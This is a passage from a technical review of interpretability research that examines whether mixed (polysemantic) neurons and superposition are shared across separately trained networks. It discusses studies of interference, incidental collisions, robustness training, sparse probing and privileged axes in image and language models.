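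The agreement also affected behaviour. Stevinson and colleagues made small changes to inputs that caused one model to name the wrong class, then gave the altered inputs to another model. The changes worked on the second model 5% of the time for uncorrelated inputs, 33% for paired ones and 98% for the ring.

Image classifiers showed similar agreement. The researchers trained them on four datasets with 10 to 200 classes each, using five seeds for each setting. The overlaps between class directions had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 across seeds. Visually similar classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to have similar directions.

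But this agreement disappeared when they started from a network already trained on millions of other images. After fine-tuning on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the network classified images almost perfectly, and the classes were about equally spaced, in an order that varied randomly between seeds. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the earlier agreement came from classes the networks found hard to tell apart, and that without such classes, nothing in the task favoured one arrangement over another. Training on the same dataset therefore doesn't guarantee shared overlaps, even in the final layer.

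### Unrelated features that interfere in two language models

The overlaps above mostly involve related features, but many polysemantic neurons respond to features with no obvious connection. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of unrelated features in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. They used existing sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 units, and measured two things for each pair of units in a layer.

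For each pair of units, they measured interference, defined as the cosine between the units' directions, and similarity of meaning. To measure similarity, they had GPT-4o-mini describe what each unit responded to, used a text-embedding model to turn each description into a vector, and took the cosine between the two vectors.

A pair counted as shared if its interference was above 0.4, its similarity of meaning was below 0.2, and its meaning had a similarity above 0.5 to that of a corresponding pair in the other model. These criteria gave 459,229 pairs. The models' layers have 512 and 768 dimensions, where random directions would typically overlap by only about 0.04, so random packing cannot explain overlaps above 0.4.

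It is much less clear how much of this structure the two models share. Gong and colleagues don't say how many interfering pairs they started with, so we can't turn the count into a percentage. They also give no baseline for how many shared pairs would arise by chance, and that number could be high. Each autoencoder has about 537 million possible pairs of units. Suppose one pair in a thousand interferes, and each unit has a similar description to 100 units in the other model. Each interfering pair then has 10,000 possible counterparts, of which about ten would interfere by chance. These figures are illustrative, but a large number of shared pairs could arise this way without any common structure. A useful control would shuffle which units interfere in one model and count the shared pairs again.

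Some of the features in these pairs may also be related. Gong and colleagues had two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini, judge all the shared pairs. At least one model found a plausible relation in 27.7% of the pairs, and both did in about 8.6%. In a separate test, GPT-5-mini compared 3,800 interfering pairs with pairs that had equally similar descriptions but little interference. It chose the interfering pair as more related 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Interference therefore partly follows relations that short descriptions miss.

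Some of the relations were simple. Playing cards were paired with economics papers, apparently because an economist is named Card. Others remained puzzling, such as the pairing of New Guinea with file compression. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) suggests that pairings based on a shared word may be common. It applied standard tests for polysemanticity to words with several meanings, and about 57% of the input pairs that activated the flagged neurons shared a word form instead of representing different concepts. Different networks could easily share such mixtures, because they receive the same word as input.

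The instability of autoencoders is a smaller concern here than it might seem, because it would hide shared pairs more often than it would create them. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found that 91.8% of units in autoencoders with 512 units had a match in one trained from another seed, but only 54.5% did in autoencoders with 32,768. If Gong and colleagues' autoencoders are equally unstable, and the two units in a pair match independently, only about 30% of pairs would survive a change of seed.

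### Effects in larger models

Gong and colleagues next asked whether the interference affects what models predict. In the small models, strengthening one feature made words associated with an interfering feature more likely, and the effect generally grew with the interference. We would roughly expect this from the geometry, since moving activations along one direction also moves them along any direction that overlaps with it.

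They then tested three larger models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. They compared prompts containing words associated with interfering features with prompts containing random words. The measure was how often a word of a target type, such as a location, entered the model's 30 most likely next words. The table gives the difference in percentage points, including for the two small models that supplied the interfering features:

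| Target type | Pythia-70M | GPT-2-Small | Llama 8B | Gemma 9B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | +1.9 | +2.0 | +2.5 | +2.1 | +3.7 |
| Number | +0.9 | −4.4 | +1.3 | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| Science | −5.5 | +4.2 | +2.1 | +0.3 | +6.0 |
| Person | −3.3 | +2.3 | +2.3 | +0.3 | +2.3 |
| Animal | −1.3 | −3.4 | +1.9 | +2.6 | +1.4 |
| Emotion | +5.5 | +3.1 | −1.4 | +0.4 | +4.5 |
| Colour | −3.9 | −1.4 | +1.0 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
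| Time | +4.0 | +10.1 | −0.4 | +1.5 | −0.8 |

In the larger models, 15 of the 24 differences are statistically significant increases. These increases are small, between 1 and 6 points, but random words would rarely produce so many. Words with high interference also did better than those with lower interference in 18 of the 24 cases.

However, the effects often don't carry over from the small models to the larger ones. For animals, the interfering words did worse than random words in both small models but significantly better in all three larger ones. For time, the interfering words worked well in both small models but had little or no effect in the larger ones. If the larger models had the same interference as the small ones, we would expect the same target types to respond, but only locations did so consistently. Some of the other increases may have a different cause, such as ordinary associations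 between the words in the prompt and the target.

In a summary for the ICLR 2026 conference, Gong and colleagues say that superposition in large language models "is NOT random". Their results count against a purely random account. Shi and colleagues describe one such account, by Lecomte and colleagues, in which random starting weights can determine which features share a neuron. Mixtures produced this way should vary from seed to seed. But the evidence from larger models supports only a weak and uneven common structure.

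### What shared interference does to a correlation

Even partly shared mixtures would change how we should interpret a match between neurons. In the earlier example, the target supplies 0.6 of the variance in one neuron and 0.8 in the other. Their correlation rises from 0.69 to 0.90 as c, the cosine between their off-target loadings, goes from 0 to 0.75. Anyone who saw the 0.90 and assumed unrelated mixtures would overestimate how clean the neurons are. If they also assumed the two were equally clean, the original formula would give each an isolation score of about 9.5, but the actual scores are 1.5 and 4.

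One feature still dominates both neurons in this example, but a high correlation doesn't require that. Suppose that the target supplies a share t of the variance in each neuron, and other features supply all the rest. The correlation is then t + (1 − t)c:

| Target's share of variance | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

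The bottom row can describe highly polysemantic neurons. For example, two neurons that each respond equally to ten features, nine of them shared, correlate at 0.9, although no feature accounts for more than a tenth of the variance in either. If networks can share mixtures, a correlation above 0.71 no longer guarantees a dominant feature, as it did under the assumption of independent mixing.

Gurnee and colleagues' rotation baseline doesn't distinguish neurons that share a mixture from neurons that share a single feature. Rotating a layer breaks up both kinds of neuron, so two neurons with the same mixture would still have a high excess correlation and count as universal.

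### The reply: similar geometry, different neurons

A defender of independent mixing can accept nearly all of this evidence, because none of the comparisons between networks shows which features share a neuron. Stevinson and colleagues compared angles between directions, and so did Gong and colleagues when they measured interference. Rotating a layer preserves these angles but can completely change the loadings on individual neurons. The success of the altered inputs doesn't show which features share a neuron either, because Stevinson and colleagues prove that the most effective change is the same for two models whose directions differ only by a rotation.

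The same applies to the theory of constructive interference. The hidden units in Prieto and colleagues' main experiments are linear, so the data can determine how much features overlap but not which units carry them.

The earlier pair of four-neuron networks shows how large the difference can be. The features overlap identically in both networks, but no neuron has an exact counterpart. With A as the target, the off-target loadings of neuron 1 in the first network have a cosine c of only 0.5 with those of its best counterparts. In a wide layer, a random rotation would typically leave c close to zero.

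This reply has a limit, because ReLU activations can't be negative, which rules out many of the rotations that would preserve the overlaps. If training also favours sparse activations, even fewer would remain, and two networks with the same geometry might then have similar neurons. The four-neuron networks show that more than one arrangement can remain even when all the loadings are positive or zero, but we don't know how many remain in a large network.

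In tests by Dravid and colleagues, matched neurons were also more selective, on average, than unmatched ones. If shared mixtures produced most of the matches, we would expect matched neurons to be about as polysemantic as the rest. The result makes it unlikely that mixtures of unrelated concepts, such as New Guinea and file compression, account for most matches. Because the difference is only an average, such mixtures could still account for a substantial minority.

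Selectivity is less useful for detecting mixtures of related features. Because the names of the Beatles occur together, two networks might both have a neuron that responds separately to each member. A judge like GPT-5.4 could easily classify that neuron as monosemantic, since it might look like a neuron for one concept. This test is therefore worst at detecting the mixtures that constructive interference makes most likely.

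### Measuring what is left after the target

Measuring c, the cosine between the off-target loadings of matched neurons, would decide between the views. Researchers would need to estimate the same features in both networks without using the neuron matches, then compute c from the two neurons' loadings on every feature except the target. They would compare the result with c for neurons that have the same target but randomly reassigned off-target features. If the values were about equal, Dravid and colleagues' assumption would hold. If c were much higher for the matched neurons, and many of them had no feature supplying half of the variance, shared mixtures would be responsible for many matches.

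For some neurons, a simpler version needs only a label for the target. Given two matched neurons for JavaScript, we could correlate their activations within JavaScript files and, separately, within other text. In the example with shares of 0.6 and 0.8, fully removing the target would leave a correlation of zero if the mixtures were unrelated and 0.75 if they were identical. However, a label would miss differences in how strongly a passage resembles JavaScript, which both neurons might respond to. Off-target features that occur together could also leave some correlation, even if the neurons shared none of them. Because both effects could raise the correlation, a result near zero would be easier to interpret than a high one.

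The Wikipedia word data would allow a cleaner test, because the true features are known. Researchers could train pairs of networks on it with a ReLU on the hidden units, so that the units are genuine neurons, and calculate c directly from the weights. They could then repeat the experiment after shuffling each word independently across the passages, which would preserve each word's frequency but destroy the co-occurrences. If c were clearly higher on the real passages than on the shuffled ones, co-occurrence would be making networks share mixtures in their neurons, and not only in their geometry. Longon and colleagues found that separately trained networks mix features differently, but they used synthetic features, so their finding can't show what natural co-occurrence does.

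## Whether superposition is the cause of mixed neurons

Mixed neurons can have causes other than the one assumed in all the views so far, that features outnumber neurons. Two features can end up in one neuron by accident even when other neurons are unused. The training method can change how many features a network keeps. A neuron can also look mixed only because we describe its inputs too narrowly. The cause matters for matching because an accidental mixture should rarely recur in a second network, while a neuron for a broad category might well recur.

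### Features that collide by chance

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) calls the accidental kind incidental polysemanticity. An earlier write-up, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works through a model with at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have its own neuron. The model resembles Elhage and colleagues' toy model, but each training input contains exactly one feature, and a penalty on the hidden layer's total activity favours storing each feature in few neurons.

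Let Wᵢₖ be the weight of feature i on neuron k. Leaving out interference and constant factors, training changes the size of this weight at the rate

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) |Wᵢₖ| − λ

The first term improves the reconstruction and is larger for larger weights. The second comes from the penalty and shrinks all non-zero weights by the same amount. A weight therefore grows only if it exceeds λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²). With λ = 0.01, this threshold is 0.1 when ‖Wᵢ‖² is 0.9, and 0.2 when it is 0.95. The threshold keeps rising until only one non-zero weight is left, usually the one that happened to be largest at the start.

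Two features collide if their largest starting weights are on the same neuron, which has a probability of 1/m. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU in the readout sets the interference to zero, as in the earlier two-feature unit, and nothing drives the features apart. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of mixed neurons is about n²/(4m). For 256 features, this gives:

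| Neurons | Expected mixed neurons |
|---|---|
| 256 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 4 |
| 16,384 | 1 |

Trained models with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 neurons followed this formula fairly closely. A model with enough neurons to give each feature its own doesn't need superposition, but collisions persist until the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features.

A commenter objected that the model's features are never active together, and predicted that the mixing would mostly disappear if they were. The researchers replied that unrelated features seldom occur together in practice. The activity penalty may also keep features on a shared neuron. If one feature's direction turns by a small angle θ towards an idle neuron, the error from joint activity falls in proportion to θ², but the penalty rises in proportion to θ. A small enough turn therefore raises the loss, even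 if separate neurons would give a better reconstruction.

A more serious limitation is that a ReLU neuron can't hold two features with opposite signs, so chance mixtures in real neurons would have to be harmless for some other reason. The write-up suggests that the two features might never appear in the same context and that the context would show which one is present, but the collision count doesn't cover that case.

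The model predicts that most neurons will match well across networks and a few will match poorly. With 1,024 neurons, about 32 of the 256 features share a neuron with another feature, and a different seed would give a different set. A neuron that represents x₁ − x₂ in one network would therefore usually correspond to two neurons in the other, one for each feature, and correlate with each at about 0.71 in absolute value. But about 77% of the features would have their own neuron in both networks, and those neurons would match almost perfectly.

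Comparing networks trained from different seeds can't separate collisions from superposition, because Dravid and colleagues expect superposition to produce different mixtures in different networks too. Comparing networks of different sizes is more informative. The collision formula gives the share of mixed neurons as n²/(4m²), which depends only on the ratio of features to neurons. Dravid and colleagues found that the unmatched share grew with network size and that the unmatched neurons became less selective. Collisions would mix a larger share of neurons in larger networks only if the number of features grew faster than the number of neurons, and such networks would eventually be in superposition anyway.

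The most direct evidence of superposition would be recovering more features from a layer than it has neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that this would show that the layer represents more features than its width, which a list of mixed neurons can't show. Overlapping directions aren't enough either. A colliding pair also has them, since its two directions are opposite, and a ReLU recovers both features. In real networks, the number of features is hard to count because the researcher chooses the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

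*Incidental polysemanticity* proposes repairing a mixed neuron by duplicating it, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training for a few more steps. The hope is that each copy takes over one feature. Success wouldn't prove that the mixing was incidental, because the duplicate gives the layer an extra neuron, which a network in superposition would also use. Separating the features using neurons the network already has, without degrading the other features, would be better evidence. The write-up does not settle whether most mixing in real networks is incidental.

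### Noise and robustness training

If a shortage of neurons fully explained mixed neurons, making neurons less mixed without enlarging the network should reduce accuracy. Training with random noise can make at least their activity much sparser without that loss. A neuron that sums many inputs also sums their noise, so the network does better with weights that pick out distinctive patterns and a negative bias that keeps the neuron inactive otherwise. In a small GPT-2 with three blocks, adding noise before the feed-forward layers reduced the share of active neurons in the second layer from 18% to 2%. Activity stayed sparse after the noise was removed, with no significant effect on performance.

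A sparsely active neuron can still respond to many features. For example, a neuron active on 2% of inputs could respond to 20 unrelated features that are each present on 0.1%. Lecomte and colleagues list noise among the causes of incidental polysemanticity, so noise may make neurons less active while leaving them polysemantic. They call for measuring how much performance a network loses as its neurons become less polysemantic, which would address more directly than sparsity does whether superposition is the cause.

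Robustness training has a clearer connection to superposition. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units on a mixture of ordinary inputs and inputs with small changes chosen to cause large errors. They measured superposition as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units, which is roughly the number of features per dimension. At a given sparsity, this measure was lower after adversarial training. In one pair of models they examined closely, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary model as in the robust one.

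One explanation, from Elimadi, is that robust models represent fewer features. He built data with 30 features scaled up sixfold and 70 scaled down to a fifth of their size. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

The setup makes this result much less surprising. At 90% sparsity, attacks changed the input by a length of about 0.9, while a weak feature was never larger than 0.2. An attack could completely overwrite any weak feature, so representing it would have helped the model little. Elimadi notes that models can be sensitive to the ratio between these two sizes. The experiment shows how robustness could reduce superposition, but not how often features in real data are this easy to overwrite.

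Gorton and Lewis also looked at a real image classifier, ResNet18, in versions trained against attacks of different strengths. They couldn't count its features, so they trained sparse autoencoders on its activations and used the reconstruction error as a proxy. The more robust versions had lower errors at the same number of active units. Gorton and Lewis could think of no cause other than reduced superposition, but the errors could also be lower because those versions represent fewer features. Suppose one layer of 512 neurons represents 400 features at right angles and another represents only 50. An autoencoder with a limited number of active units may well reconstruct the second layer better, although neither layer has any superposition.

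These results are compatible with superposition. They suggest that training can relieve the shortage of neurons by reducing the number of features, so the data alone doesn't determine how crowded a layer is. The toy models' hidden units have no privileged basis, however, so the experiments don't show that single neurons became cleaner. If neurons do become cleaner in real networks, two robust networks should have more matching neurons than two ordinary networks of the same size. The collision formula also predicts more matches, because going from 100 features to 30 would cut the expected number of chance mixtures by about 90%. More matches would therefore show that fewer features compete for neurons, but not which kind of mixing had declined.

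### What counts as one feature

Sparse probing turns the earlier question of whether a neuron for cats and dogs is mixed into one that can be measured. A k-sparse probe is a classifier that uses at most k neurons to predict a label, such as "this text is French". *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* ran such probes for more than 100 labels on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

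With k = 1, the probe's errors can indicate how the neuron's category differs from the label. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that have the label, and recall is the share of labelled inputs that the probe flags. A neuron for French nouns has high precision but low recall as a detector of French. The cat-and-dog neuron has full recall as a detector of cats, but its precision is 50% if cats and dogs are equally common.

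*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* acknowledges that low precision with high recall can mean either a broader feature or an unrelated mixture. A neuron for cats and combination locks, for example, would get these scores when tested as a cat neuron. To tell the two cases apart, we have to look at the false positives and judge whether they belong with the cats. The comparison inputs matter too. If a dataset contains only politicians' names and random words, a probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for people in general.

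*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* raises the same problem because it found shared word forms behind many apparently polysemantic responses. A neuron that responds to one word with several meanings looks mixed when its inputs are grouped by meaning, even though they all share a word form. The result comes from real language models, so misdescription is a practical problem, but it covers only one kind of misleading category.

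If a neuron looks mixed because it has been misdescribed, it should match well across networks, since both networks can learn the broader category it represents. If each network mixes features independently, a neuron for cats and combination locks should have no good match in the other network. A good match is therefore a reason to look for a better description of a neuron that seems polysemantic, but it doesn't prove that one exists, because features that often occur together might be mixed in the same way in both networks.

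The opposite mistake is to treat a compound as a single feature. Suppose one neuron detects "social" and another detects "security" just after it, each with an activation of 1. Their sum is 2 for "social security" and at most 1 otherwise, so a probe on both neurons (k = 2) with a cutoff of 1.5 detects the phrase perfectly. Neither neuron is mixed, so needing several neurons to detect a feature is not by itself evidence of superposition.

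The neurons' responses to other inputs are better evidence. In the early layers of the Pythia models, the neurons that together identified phrases such as "social security" each responded to many unrelated word sequences, as we would expect if a layer has to represent far more phrases than it has neurons. Toy models handle superposition with large weights and negative biases, and this pattern also suggested more superposition in the first quarter of the layers. Neurons in the middle layers seemed more dedicated to single features, such as whether the text is Python code. The early-layer evidence is among the best support for superposition in neurons because it comes from real networks, but it is still indirect. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* does not declare any neuron conclusively monosemantic.

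Network size can also affect how finely neurons divide features. As the Pythia models grew, some features gained dedicated neurons, some split into narrower features, and many showed no clear pattern. Splitting lowers correlations between neurons in networks of different sizes, even when no neuron mixes unrelated features. If a small network has one neuron for a rare feature, and a large network has two neurons that each respond to half of its occurrences, the small network's neuron correlates at about 0.71 with each. Dravid and colleagues reduced this problem by pairing models of similar size.

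### Whether individual axes line up

Other researchers have tested whether networks share the same axes, without interpreting what each axis means. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, report that axes are consistent between the brains of different people, between image or sound networks with different designs and objectives, and between brains and networks. They also found that these axes allow fewer active neurons and less wiring, which gives a reason other than chance for two systems to develop similar neurons.

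In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether privileged axes help with a task. They trained 180 small image classifiers, half to match the axes of a reference network in one layer and half to avoid them. They scored the match with the measure from *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), which is sensitive to the responses of individual neurons. Whichever layer was used, the networks that matched the reference classified images more accurately, and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

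The accuracy gap may come partly from the layer's overall geometry, which affects the score along with the axes. Networks trained to lower the score may have lost useful information, and those trained to raise it may have learned from a good reference. Training a third group to match a rotated copy of the reference would separate the effect of the axes from that of the geometry, because the rotated copy has the same geometry but different axes.

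*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for axes to agree. The argument applies to two ReLU networks when, in two successive layers, an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) converts one network's inputs to its ReLUs into the other's. Each ReLU bends the response of the next layer where its input crosses zero. An affine map can't remove a bend, so the other network needs a ReLU that bends at the same place. Each neuron in use must therefore have a counterpart with the same input up to a constant factor, which may be negative. A neuron is in use if its input takes both signs and the next layer gives it a non-zero weight. If no network of that design can solve the task with fewer than 600 neurons in use, at least 60% of a 1,000-neuron layer must match.

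The earlier pair of four-neuron networks shows why it matters whether the ReLUs change their inputs. A linear map converts one network's activations exactly into the other's, but no neuron has an exact counterpart. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the inputs to these ReLUs are never negative, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.

The theorem applies to mixed neurons as well as clean ones, so two networks that meet its conditions would share their mixtures, contrary to what Dravid and colleagues assume. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that, for minimal networks on hard enough tasks, a linear relation in the last layer extends back through the earlier layers. Real networks probably don't come close to meeting these conditions. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicate neurons, which a minimal network wouldn't have, and most neurons in their models had no close counterpart in the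 other models. Yamins and Nayebi prove weaker versions for approximate relations, so partial agreement between axes would fit their theory.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, found such a partial agreement in 12 language models from six families. They matched each unit of a target to the most correlated axis of a language model on some sentences, then measured the correlation on others. Next, they randomly rotated the model's axes and repeated the comparison. The targets were other language models and brain scans from two experiments in which people read the same sentences:

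| Target | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences are small but consistent. Rotation lowered the average agreement in all 12 pairs of language models, and every model's agreement with the brain in both experiments. Two Pythia models that differed only in their seed agreed more overall, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their agreement by about as much as it did for the other pairs. However, the original axes did worse than the best rotation de Varda and colleagues could find, so the researchers call these axes partially canonical.

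The axes in this study are coordinates of the models' hidden states, which in a transformer are the residual stream. No activation function acts directly on these coordinates, so the effect could be larger for feed-forward neurons. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) traces privileged axes to activation functions, though de Varda and colleagues mention that other operations on single coordinates, and the Adam optimiser, may also favour certain axes.

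An average difference of 0.02 could mean that nearly every axis is slightly aligned or that a few are strongly aligned. If rotation never raised an axis's correlation, it could have lowered the correlation by 0.5 or more for at most about 4% of the axes. That would be compatible with the small share of universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in feed-forward layers using a similar rotation baseline. Measuring each axis's match separately would show which is true, and examining the best-matched axes could then show whether they carry one feature, a broad category or a shared mixture.
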